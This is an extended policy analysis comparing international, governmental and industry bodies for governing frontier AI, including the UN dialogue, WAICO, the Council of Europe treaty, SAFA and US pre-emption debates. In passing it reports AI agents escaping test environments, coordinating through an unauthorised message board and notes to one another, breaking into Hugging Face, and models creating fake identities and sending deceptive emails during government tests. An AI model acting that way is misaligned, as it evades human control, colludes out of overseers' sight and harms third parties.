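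The panel can move fairly quickly by UN standards when it doesn't have to wait for its annual report. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face. The panel published a detailed account in September, as the General Assembly opened, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The account gave every government the same information about an incident that most had no means of investigating.

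### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue's first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. It covered the opportunities of AI, safety, human rights, and the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't. Six months of consultations had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with things such as skills, infrastructure and expertise) first. Most other groups put safety first.

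This difference matters for any plan to regulate frontier models through the UN. A government with no labs and few computers may care about engineered pandemics, but it can't do much about a lab in San Francisco, whereas it can use its vote to ask for computers and other help at home. A universal forum will therefore spend much of its time on access and training. That is a fair use of a body that represents everyone, but it leaves less time for testing frontier models.

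Companies could attend and speak alongside governments, but there was no binding decision for them to influence. Some of their executives have a more prominent role in the AI for Good Global Commission, a separate body that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch that month. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state from Rwanda, Estonia and Nigeria, as well as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, a concern that has little to do with the dangers of frontier models.

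The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The session produced no negotiated agreement. Brookings brought specialists together two weeks later. Several saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, with the panel's next report as evidence.

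### The Security Council and the veto

In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development to agree on "red lines" and on independent checks that companies comply. He gave an AI that escapes its test environment as an example of one that is too powerful. He was speaking to the Human Rights Council, which can't bind states (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). A year earlier, more than 200 prominent people had asked governments to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026, but governments had not done so by the time Türk spoke.

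The Security Council is different because it can impose legal duties on every country. On 23 September, France used its turn as chair to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, where Altman and Amodei spoke. France argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that they could use for attacks.

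*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency, summarises the positions taken at the UN Security Council. France wanted countries to write rules together within the UN. China called for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and safety. Russia said each country should decide its own controls, and any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to pause, and warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

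All four countries have a veto. The United States and Russia each rejected outside control over their AI, so a binding resolution is very unlikely for now. A severe incident could change this, as the attacks of September 2001 did for terrorism. Within weeks, the Council ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism, which would have taken years by treaty. Its members agreed because they all wanted to stop the same people, whereas a rule on frontier models would restrict some of the permanent members' own companies.

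### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty. The organisation will be headquartered in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

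President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the "Global South", a term for developing countries. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology. That remark applies equally to a US-led forum and to an organisation in which one member has far more AI than all the others.

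Xinhua's two reports describe general aims but do not mention standards, tests or penalties. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They spoke a week after the signing, so their judgement may prove premature, as the IAEA also had little to do in its first years.

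WAICO is an organisation of governments, and the reports mention no role for companies. Chinese labs will presumably influence it through the Chinese government. Western governments seem to be staying away by choice, since China presents the organisation as open to the world.

China has little model access to offer WAICO's members, because anyone can already download many of the best Chinese models. Altman's forum could take away a member's access to American models, but leaving WAICO would cost a country little access to Chinese ones. That makes membership attractive to governments that worry about an American cut-off, but it also leaves WAICO with very little leverage to enforce rules. WAICO could still offer training, computing or cheap data centres, which China can provide to some countries and withhold from others.

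WAICO could matter more for Chinese labs than for its smaller members. The Chinese government can give orders to DeepSeek and Z.ai, which no American standards body or European regulator can do. If Beijing wanted to show that its labs met some international standard, it would probably find an organisation in Shanghai easier to accept than one in Washington. So far Beijing has not committed to doing anything like this.

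Some governments are joining several initiatives at once. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July, three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals. In September its president also signed a call for international oversight of frontier models. This is sensible for a country without a frontier lab, because nobody knows yet which body will control access to the technology.

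### What the Council of Europe's treaty requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Like the organisation's earlier convention on cybercrime, it is open to countries outside Europe. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and six smaller European countries signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025.

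A government that ratifies the convention must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights. People whose rights an AI system seriously affects must be able to get enough information to challenge a decision, and have somewhere to complain. If a welfare office used AI to stop someone's payments, for example, it would need records of how it used the system, and the person would need an effective way to contest the result.

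These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each government declares whether it will apply the treaty's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. If a private bank used AI to refuse someone a loan, a country that applied the duties directly would owe that person the same protections as the welfare claimant. A country that chose other measures could probably rely on its existing discrimination law and some official guidance.

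The choice was a compromise between the United States and some other non-European countries, which wanted the treaty to deal mainly with governments, and the EU, which wanted it to cover companies as well. Since companies build nearly all frontier models, a party can join the treaty without placing any new legal duty on a frontier developer.

Governments also need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, although they must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all, and it covers research and development only once a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The break-in at Hugging Face might meet that last condition, because it exposed other people's data. But the convention would probably not cover a lab that trained a model with dangerous knowledge of biology and kept it for internal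 use.

The treaty has light enforcement, with no inspectors or fines. Governments report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes mostly by negotiation. Each country must set up independent oversight at home, so how well the treaty works depends largely on its members' own institutions. It adds little for companies in the EU, because the EU implements it through the AI Act and other existing laws.

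The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. By September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, it had none. The negotiators had weakened the text partly to keep the United States involved, but by 2025 the country had a president who opposed international rules for AI. The concession produced an American signature, but ratification is unlikely. An American government has only four years to negotiate, sign and ratify a treaty before a successor that may not want it can take office.

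The convention was written mainly to address problems like discrimination and surveillance, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed attempt to control frontier models. Governments have also turned weak frameworks into strong rules. The Vienna Convention of 1985 obliged countries to do very little about the ozone layer, but two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage it. By then, scientists had found a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and the few companies that made the chemicals expected to be able to sell substitutes. A few companies dominate AI too, but they have no safe substitute that they would be as willing to sell.

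### Why the United States refuses

The United States has consistently opposed international control of AI since Trump returned to office. At the Security Council in September 2025, its delegate said the country would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* identifies the delegate as Kratsios. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he used almost the same words in New Delhi in February 2026, a day after Altman's speech at the same summit.

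In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration objected that international efforts tend to promote burdensome regulation and values that differ from American ones, and that China has growing influence over them. It wants instead to sell the world American chips, models and cloud services, so that American standards spread with the products (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). This is a reasonable strategy for the country with three-quarters of the computing power, but it depends on foreign customers trusting the supplier. Many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about their access to American models after the government held back Fable 5 in June.

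The refusal has limits. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical" of supranational governing bodies but open to working with allies on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In September the United States agreed with China on a channel for handling AI incidents. Washington seems willing to exchange warnings and information as long as no outside body can tell it or its companies what to do.

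The United States will also sign declarations that place no obligations on companies. Within days of Kratsios's speech in New Delhi, it joined more than 80 countries, including China and Russia, in signing the summit's declaration. The text is non-binding and stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", MeriTalk reports. The first summit in this series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, focused much more on safety and had 28 signatories. The commitments have become easier to accept as the number of signatories has grown.

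In early September the United States persuaded every member of the G20, the group of large economies, to endorse its "Carolina Principles". These favour existing regulators over new ones for AI, and rules about harms that have already occurred over rules about hypothetical ones. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) suggests that the agreement was tactical for Beijing and that Europeans still had concerns. Existing regulators are often a good choice, since a bank supervisor knows more about lending, and a medical regulator more about diagnosis, than a new AI office would. But in most countries no existing regulator knows how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and regulating only after harm has occurred would mean waiting for an outbreak.

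### The call for an international institution

Less than three weeks later, a group of leaders asked for something quite different. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. A 21st country had joined by the next day, when the Dutch government published it. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, headed the list. (Norway had also paid for Camelli and de Mooij's paper.)

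The call has three parts. Companies should have safety procedures that include mandatory testing before release, and should give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold.

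The wording is more cautious than the headlines suggested. It calls on companies to develop the procedures that contain the mandatory tests, without committing governments to require them by law. The proposed institution would convene governments when AI reaches a dangerous threshold, but the text gives it no power to stop a lab. The text still goes further than the New Delhi and G20 texts, because under it governments would agree in advance on which capabilities are dangerous.

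Germany, Canada, Australia and Türkiye endorsed both the G20's Carolina Principles and the September call. The two are compatible on institutions, since an international body could set a test and leave existing national regulators to apply it. They are harder to reconcile on harm, because testing a model before release is meant to find dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet, and the Carolina Principles treat such dangers as a weak basis for rules. These governments may have signed the principles to please Washington and the call because they agreed with it.

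The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Without the United States and China, the signatories can't have more than about a tenth of the computing power that the UN panel counted. Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) puts the number of countries at about 30 by early November.

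Other governments want to go further or have different worries. President Erdoğan of Türkiye told the General Assembly that a UN convention on AI was long overdue. Pakistan supported slowing frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Pakistan's concern is reasonable, because if the leading countries stopped at today's capabilities and tightened control of their existing models, they would keep their lead, and a rule against dangerous training could stop anyone else from catching up.

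In November, France added a text that companies could sign too. The declaration states that no country, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)). According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the French initiative and promised to have ways to shut down their systems, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the initiative lacks enforcement power.

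### What governments can and can't deliver

The main argument for leaving AI to governments is that they can make rules for everyone on their territory. A lab that refuses to join SAFA still has to follow American law. The Commerce Department showed this in June when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, which no industry body could have done.

However, that power is very unevenly spread. The American and Chinese governments can give orders to most of the frontier developers, and the EU can set conditions for selling to its large market. Most other governments in Geneva have no comparable power over a lab. Including them makes an agreement fairer but not much easier to enforce, and it can be enforced against American and Chinese labs only if Washington and Beijing agree. The specialists at the Brookings meeting expected little from the UN unless those two governments cooperated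 on specific issues.

There is a good case for including the others anyway. A pandemic started with an AI model's help would reach Kenya and Panama as well as California, and the governments of those countries have a right to a say in how much of that risk is acceptable. They would also raise questions that the labs and their home governments have little reason to ask, such as whether a safety rule will shut poorer countries out of the technology. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council in 2025 that global rules should limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power".

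The complaint that governments are slow is partly right. The UN took five years to arrange a two-day discussion, and the Council of Europe's treaty had no ratifications a year after it opened. But a single government, or a few that already agree, can act in days. Most of the delay comes from negotiating a text that many countries can accept. It makes sense to keep those negotiations for the few questions that need them, such as what level of danger is intolerable, and to leave the details of testing to smaller groups that can revise them every few months.

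Governments also lack expertise, and more meetings won't fix that. The UN panel has to work with existing research, while the labs hold the most important evidence. Governments could give the panel some of that evidence without a treaty. The EU and California already require labs to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. All three could remove the trade secrets and security details from those reports and pass them to the panel. The countries that called for shared reporting in September could require the same reports from any lab that sells to them.

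The signatories could do more than that without waiting for the US government. Eight of the first 20 countries are EU members, and the AI Act already makes labs assess the most serious risks of the models they sell there. The other 12 could require an independent evaluator to test each frontier model before it enters their markets, and all accept the same test to keep the cost down. A lab might comply to avoid losing access to Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates at once. It might also withhold its best models, or ask the White House to threaten tariffs. The countries would then have to decide whether to keep the requirement and accept those consequences.

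Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI when the United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency. He will need a text that the United States can sign, and the US–China incident channel is a more promising starting point than a new regulator. Governments could agree, for example, to warn each other within 72 hours when an AI system escapes its developer's control. None of them can now count on such a warning, and the agreement would not give any international body power over a lab.

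## Legitimacy, coverage and enforcement compared

Banks, airlines and stockbrokers follow common rules mainly because a government can shut them out of a market if they don't. The bodies that AI companies have founded or planned don't yet have this government backing. Several of the bodies that set rules for the older industries also lacked it at first, and most of those took a decade or more to get it.

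| Body | Who writes the rules | Who is covered | Who checks | What a breach costs | Time from founding until a breach could be expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Governments | Most states, but the five nuclear powers only by choice | Its own inspectors | A report to the Security Council, possibly sanctions | 13 years |
| Basel Committee | Central banks and supervisors | International banks in most countries | National supervisors | Loss of a licence at home or abroad | 18 years |
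| FATF | Governments | Over 200 jurisdictions | Assessors | A public listing and less money from abroad | 11 years |
| ICAO, with American ratings | Governments | 193 states | ICAO's auditors and the FAA | No new flights to the United States | 45 years |
| INPO | Nuclear utilities | Every American nuclear operator | Permanent staff and peers | Higher premiums and trouble with the NRC | About 8 years |
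| Responsible Care | Chemical companies | Members of the trade association | The companies, later hired auditors | Expulsion, in theory | No clear case |
| FINRA | Its board and staff, with SEC approval | Almost every firm that trades for the public | Its examiners | Expulsion from the business | About a year |
| ISO and IEC on AI | National standards bodies | Whoever chooses to comply | Private certifiers | A lost certificate | Depends on customers and laws |
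| EU Code, with the AI Act | Independent experts | Signatories, while the Act covers the rest | The European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | About a year |
| Company safety policies | Each company | Companies that wrote one, and now large developers under state laws | The company, now also state officials | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Just over 2 years |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members | Its members | Nobody | Nothing | No binding rules |
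| September 2026 accord | Companies and the White House | Six companies | Auditors the companies hire | Embarrassment | Not yet |
| SAFA (planned) | Three AI companies | Undecided | Undecided | Unknown | Not launched |
| Altman's forum (proposed) | Governments, experts and others | Participating countries and companies | Unclear | Loss of access to American models | Not founded |
| European treaty | Governments | Public authorities, and companies as each government decides | National oversight bodies | No fines | No ratifications in its first year |
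| WAICO | Its member governments | Unclear | Unclear | None announced | Founded in July 2026 |

Some of these dates are a matter of judgement. FATF published its first blacklist in 2000, and the FAA began rating foreign regulators in 1992, long after ICAO had set standards for them to meet. INPO graded plants from its early years, but the executives responsible for Peach Bottom did not lose their jobs until 1988.

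FINRA's predecessor and the EU Code needed only about a year because legislators had acted first. Company safety policies are the most encouraging precedent for industry, but California only had to make companies do what they had already said they would. A common limit on dangerous abilities would be harder to pass because it would stop some labs and not others.

### Counting who is covered

How much of the AI industry a scheme covers depends heavily on what one counts. Of the twelve leading developers below, six are American, four are Chinese, one is Canadian and one is French. Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, while the leading American labs keep their best models closed.

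| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | EU Code | September accord | SAFA | Home government signed the European treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder | Yes |
| Anthropic (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder | Yes |
| Google (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder | Yes |
| Microsoft (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Undecided | Yes |
| Meta (US) | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Not at first | Yes |
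| xAI (US) | No | Yes | Safety chapter | Yes | Undecided | Yes |
| Cohere (Canada) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Undecided | Yes |
| Mistral (France) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Undecided | Through the EU |
| Z.ai (China) | No | Yes | No | No | Undecided | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | No | No | Undecided | No |
| Alibaba (China) | No | No | No | No | Undecided | No |
| Moonshot (China) | No | No | No | No | Undecided | No |
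| **Companies, of 12** | 4 or 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| **Home countries, of 4** | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Makers of the three strongest models** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

It is unclear whether Meta is still a member of the Frontier Model Forum. In August 2026 the forum's home page listed only the four founders, so Meta and Amazon may have left, or the page may have been incomplete.

SAFA would start with a quarter of the companies and one of the four countries, but its founders make all three of the strongest public models, so its supporters and critics can both cite accurate figures. The Seoul commitments score highest on every measure but carry no penalty. Companies and governments probably sign more readily when they risk little by signing, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that a scheme works.

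The EU figure of seven counts only signatories in this group of twelve. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI for the safety chapter, and 15 of these 22 are outside the group. The figure of seven understates Europe's reach, because the AI Act applies to any of the twelve that puts a model on the European market. But it would be difficult to fine a Chinese developer with no European office, and copies of its model would stay online.

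The treaty column shows even less than it seems to, since a government's signature places no duty on a developer.

How many developers a forum needs to cover depends on the danger. If AI may soon drive its own development beyond human control, the labs closest to building such AI matter most, and a body with three members could be enough for a while. To prevent someone from using a model to make a pathogen, the forum would need to cover every developer whose models are capable enough to help. A single open-weight release from an uncovered developer would make that help available to anyone who wanted it, so covering eleven of twelve such developers might prevent much less than eleven-twelfths of the harm.

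SAFA's coverage is likely to get worse as open models catch up, because three of the four Chinese developers belong to none of the voluntary schemes.

### The argument over company-written rules

The best argument for letting companies write the rules is that they know things nobody else does. According to Nolan, OpenAI's own researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. A government investigator would have needed OpenAI's help even to know where to look.

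Government testers also make mistakes. During hacking tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. The incidents show that public testers still need experience, but they are hardly a reason to leave testing to the labs, whose own tests had led to break-ins.

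Companies can also start now, while a government may take years to agree on a rule. Even then, the government may be no more representative than a company. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects to company rule-making but is just as critical of the US government. In September, President Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. He then signed the accord with six of them. The next morning Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, revealed an investigation into several of the signatories, and days later Trump appointed him to the task force that deals with them.

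The accord endorses regular meetings between the companies to set safety standards. Austin describes this as something like a soft antitrust waiver, which the administration could ignore if it disliked what the companies agreed. The waiver is weak anyway, because a president's signature on an accord doesn't change the Sherman Act or stop customers from suing. But it gives the companies a reason to agree on standards the White House likes, so their rules may not reflect their own best judgement.

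The case against company-written rules is simplest when the rules decide how much harm to accept. Austin quotes Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. This view is defensible, and people take the same attitude to cars. However, OpenAI earns money from the benefits, while many of the people who would suffer the harm are not its customers. The companies' expertise helps them estimate how likely a harm is, but gives them no special right to decide that other people should bear it.

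Companies therefore have a good claim to write the tests but a poor one to set the pass mark. The choice of what to test for also matters, so a public body could name the dangers before the companies' experts design the tests.

### What the companies outside want

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, agrees that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere has signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code. But he objects to who writes the rules. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he compares the big labs' plan with the SEC's decision in 1975 to recognise three credit-rating agencies for its capital rules. The SEC never published criteria for joining them, and 25 years later there were still only three. Gomez leaves out that the SEC recognised several others in between, which disappeared through mergers. His main point still holds, because an official list without published criteria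 protected the firms already on it.

Gomez's other example is the exemption from European competition law that carmakers won in 1985. They argued that modern cars were complex, safety-critical machines and that manufacturers needed control over who sold and serviced them. The argument was partly true, but the exemption also kept independent garages out. SAFA's power to certify auditors could similarly exclude other auditors if SAFA recognised only firms its founders already used. Publishing the criteria and allowing appeals to someone outside SAFA would remove much of this risk.

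The cartel charge is weaker on open models, because the three founders disagree about them. OpenAI and Google signed a July letter supporting open-weight AI, as did nearly every big AI company except Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. All three could still gain from a testing process that smaller rivals struggle to afford.

According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta's Zuckerberg rejects review before release but would give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Meta dislikes regulation, but this proposal has merit because officials could learn about a dangerous ability months earlier, when changing the model is cheaper. However, officials can't tell from a partly trained model what the finished one will do, and the plan has no step at which anyone could stop a release. Zuckerberg's essay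 also doesn't mention external audits, which the accord he drafted requires.

Other companies are writing their own rules. The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed guidelines in August (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). It has far more members than SAFA. If both bodies issued certificates, customers would have trouble telling them apart.

### What the public and other governments want

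Austin argues that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, and cites two American polls. In a Wall Street Journal poll, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development."

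These figures weaken the case for having no rules, but they don't establish who should write them. The first figure suggests that a majority wants Washington involved. The second combines AI development with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons. The 86% is the most striking figure but the least useful for choosing between institutions, because "independent" could describe a federal agency, a university or SAFA with a few outside directors. It would be more useful to ask people to choose between those bodies and to tell them who pays for each.

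The polls also cover only Americans. Governments without AI companies have a different concern, and Pakistan told the UN that it feared gatekeeping. A Kenyan official could in theory influence a FATF standard through a regional body or an ISO standard through a vote, but no similar route has been reported for SAFA. Adding American public representatives to SAFA's board would make it more legitimate to Americans but do little for its legitimacy among Kenyans.

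### What went with norms that held

In the more successful bodies, members usually had something to lose by leaving, someone else inspected them, and a public authority could step in. FINRA meets all three conditions, and so did INPO if the insurer and the NRC are included. The 2023 White House pledges met none of them, and neither did Responsible Care in its first decade.

Some cases don't fit this pattern well. MCP spread without inspectors or penalties, so the three features seem to matter only when a company can gain by cheating. Outside audits did little to improve Responsible Care, so inspection alone isn't enough.

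The NASDAQ scandal is harder to explain, because the dealers' association had all three features and still protected the dealers until outsiders studied the price data. This suggests adding published data as a fourth feature, but INPO has probably done a good job while keeping its grades secret.

Video games may be the hardest case for the view that industry norms need the threat of law behind them. American game companies set up a ratings board in 1994, when Congress was threatening to do it for them. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent games to children, which left little prospect of a legal backstop. The ratings survived anyway, largely because console makers and big shops refuse unrated games. Cloud companies could do something similar by refusing to host a model that had failed an agreed test. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which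 run the largest clouds, also make models, so they would be shutting out competitors. And a developer could still publish its weights elsewhere.

A backstop also helps only if the authority wants more safety than the industry does, as the NRC did. But Austin reports that an official at the Federal Trade Commission explained its AI investigation by saying the United States must win the race "absolutely". If SAFA recommended a pause, the government might well step in to prevent it.

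This comparison rests on about a dozen cases that were not chosen at random. AI executives cited several of them because they are famous successes, while failed associations tend to leave few records. A penalty for leaving and a public backstop also usually occur together, often because the backstop creates the penalty, so these cases can't show which of the two restrains members. Causation may also run the other way, because governments are more willing to enforce a norm that most companies already find bearable. The pattern is a reason to doubt that SAFA will restrain its founders, but it falls well short of proof.

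### Voluntary first, law later

Supporters of SAFA and the accord mostly accept that law should follow, but they argue that legislators can't yet write good law. This argument has some merit. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) finds significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it. A mistaken company norm is also easier to change than a mistaken statute.

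The danger is that the voluntary step reduces the pressure that would have produced a law. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. SAFA would be the second such organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have founded in under four years.

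If a voluntary body delays a law, the delay could cancel the body's benefit. Suppose the body would cut the risk by 20% from its first year, and the law would cut it by 60% from the third year. Over five years, the law alone gives three years of protection at 60%. If the voluntary body starts now but delays the law by one year, the result is three years at 20% and two at 60%, which adds up to the same protection. A longer delay would make the voluntary body harmful overall. If the voluntary body were stronger or the law weaker, it would take a longer delay to cancel the benefit.

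But SAFA can't delay a law that Congress wasn't going to pass, so at the federal level the voluntary step probably does little harm for now. That could change quickly after a serious accident, when companies could point to SAFA as evidence that someone was already dealing with the problem.

The EU avoided much of this by passing the law first and letting companies choose how to comply. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but Meta's refusal shows that they could decline the Code, though they still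 had to comply with the law.

### Whether states may go further

The more immediate risk is to the states, where most American lawmaking on frontier AI has happened. Congress can pre-empt (override) state laws with a federal one. States may add stricter rules if the federal law is a "floor", but not if it is a "ceiling".

Whether federal rules set a floor or a ceiling would immediately affect California. In November the state unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If federal law required only annual audits, California could still require the monitors under a floor, but not under a ceiling, even if the audits were weak. The latest version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight in a civilian agency, sets a floor.

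The three companies behind SAFA differ on whether federal law should pre-empt state AI laws. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic opposes pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. OpenAI treats state laws as a step towards a national standard, and its June blueprint would then stop states from adding to that standard. Google has taken no explicit position. Under Anthropic's condition, states could still lose their powers in exchange for a law that one developer considered strong enough.

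Companies have a fair argument for a ceiling. Fifty states could each demand a slightly different biological test, and labs would then spend time on paperwork that their safety researchers could have used better. Congress could avoid this by adopting SAFA's standards and barring the states from adding to them, but then three companies would have written the strictest rules that any American developer had to follow, a much bigger role than running a voluntary association.

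Congress could give the companies most of the uniformity they want without going that far. It could require every state to accept the same test, so that a lab would run it only once, and still let states demand monitors, audits or a stricter pass mark.
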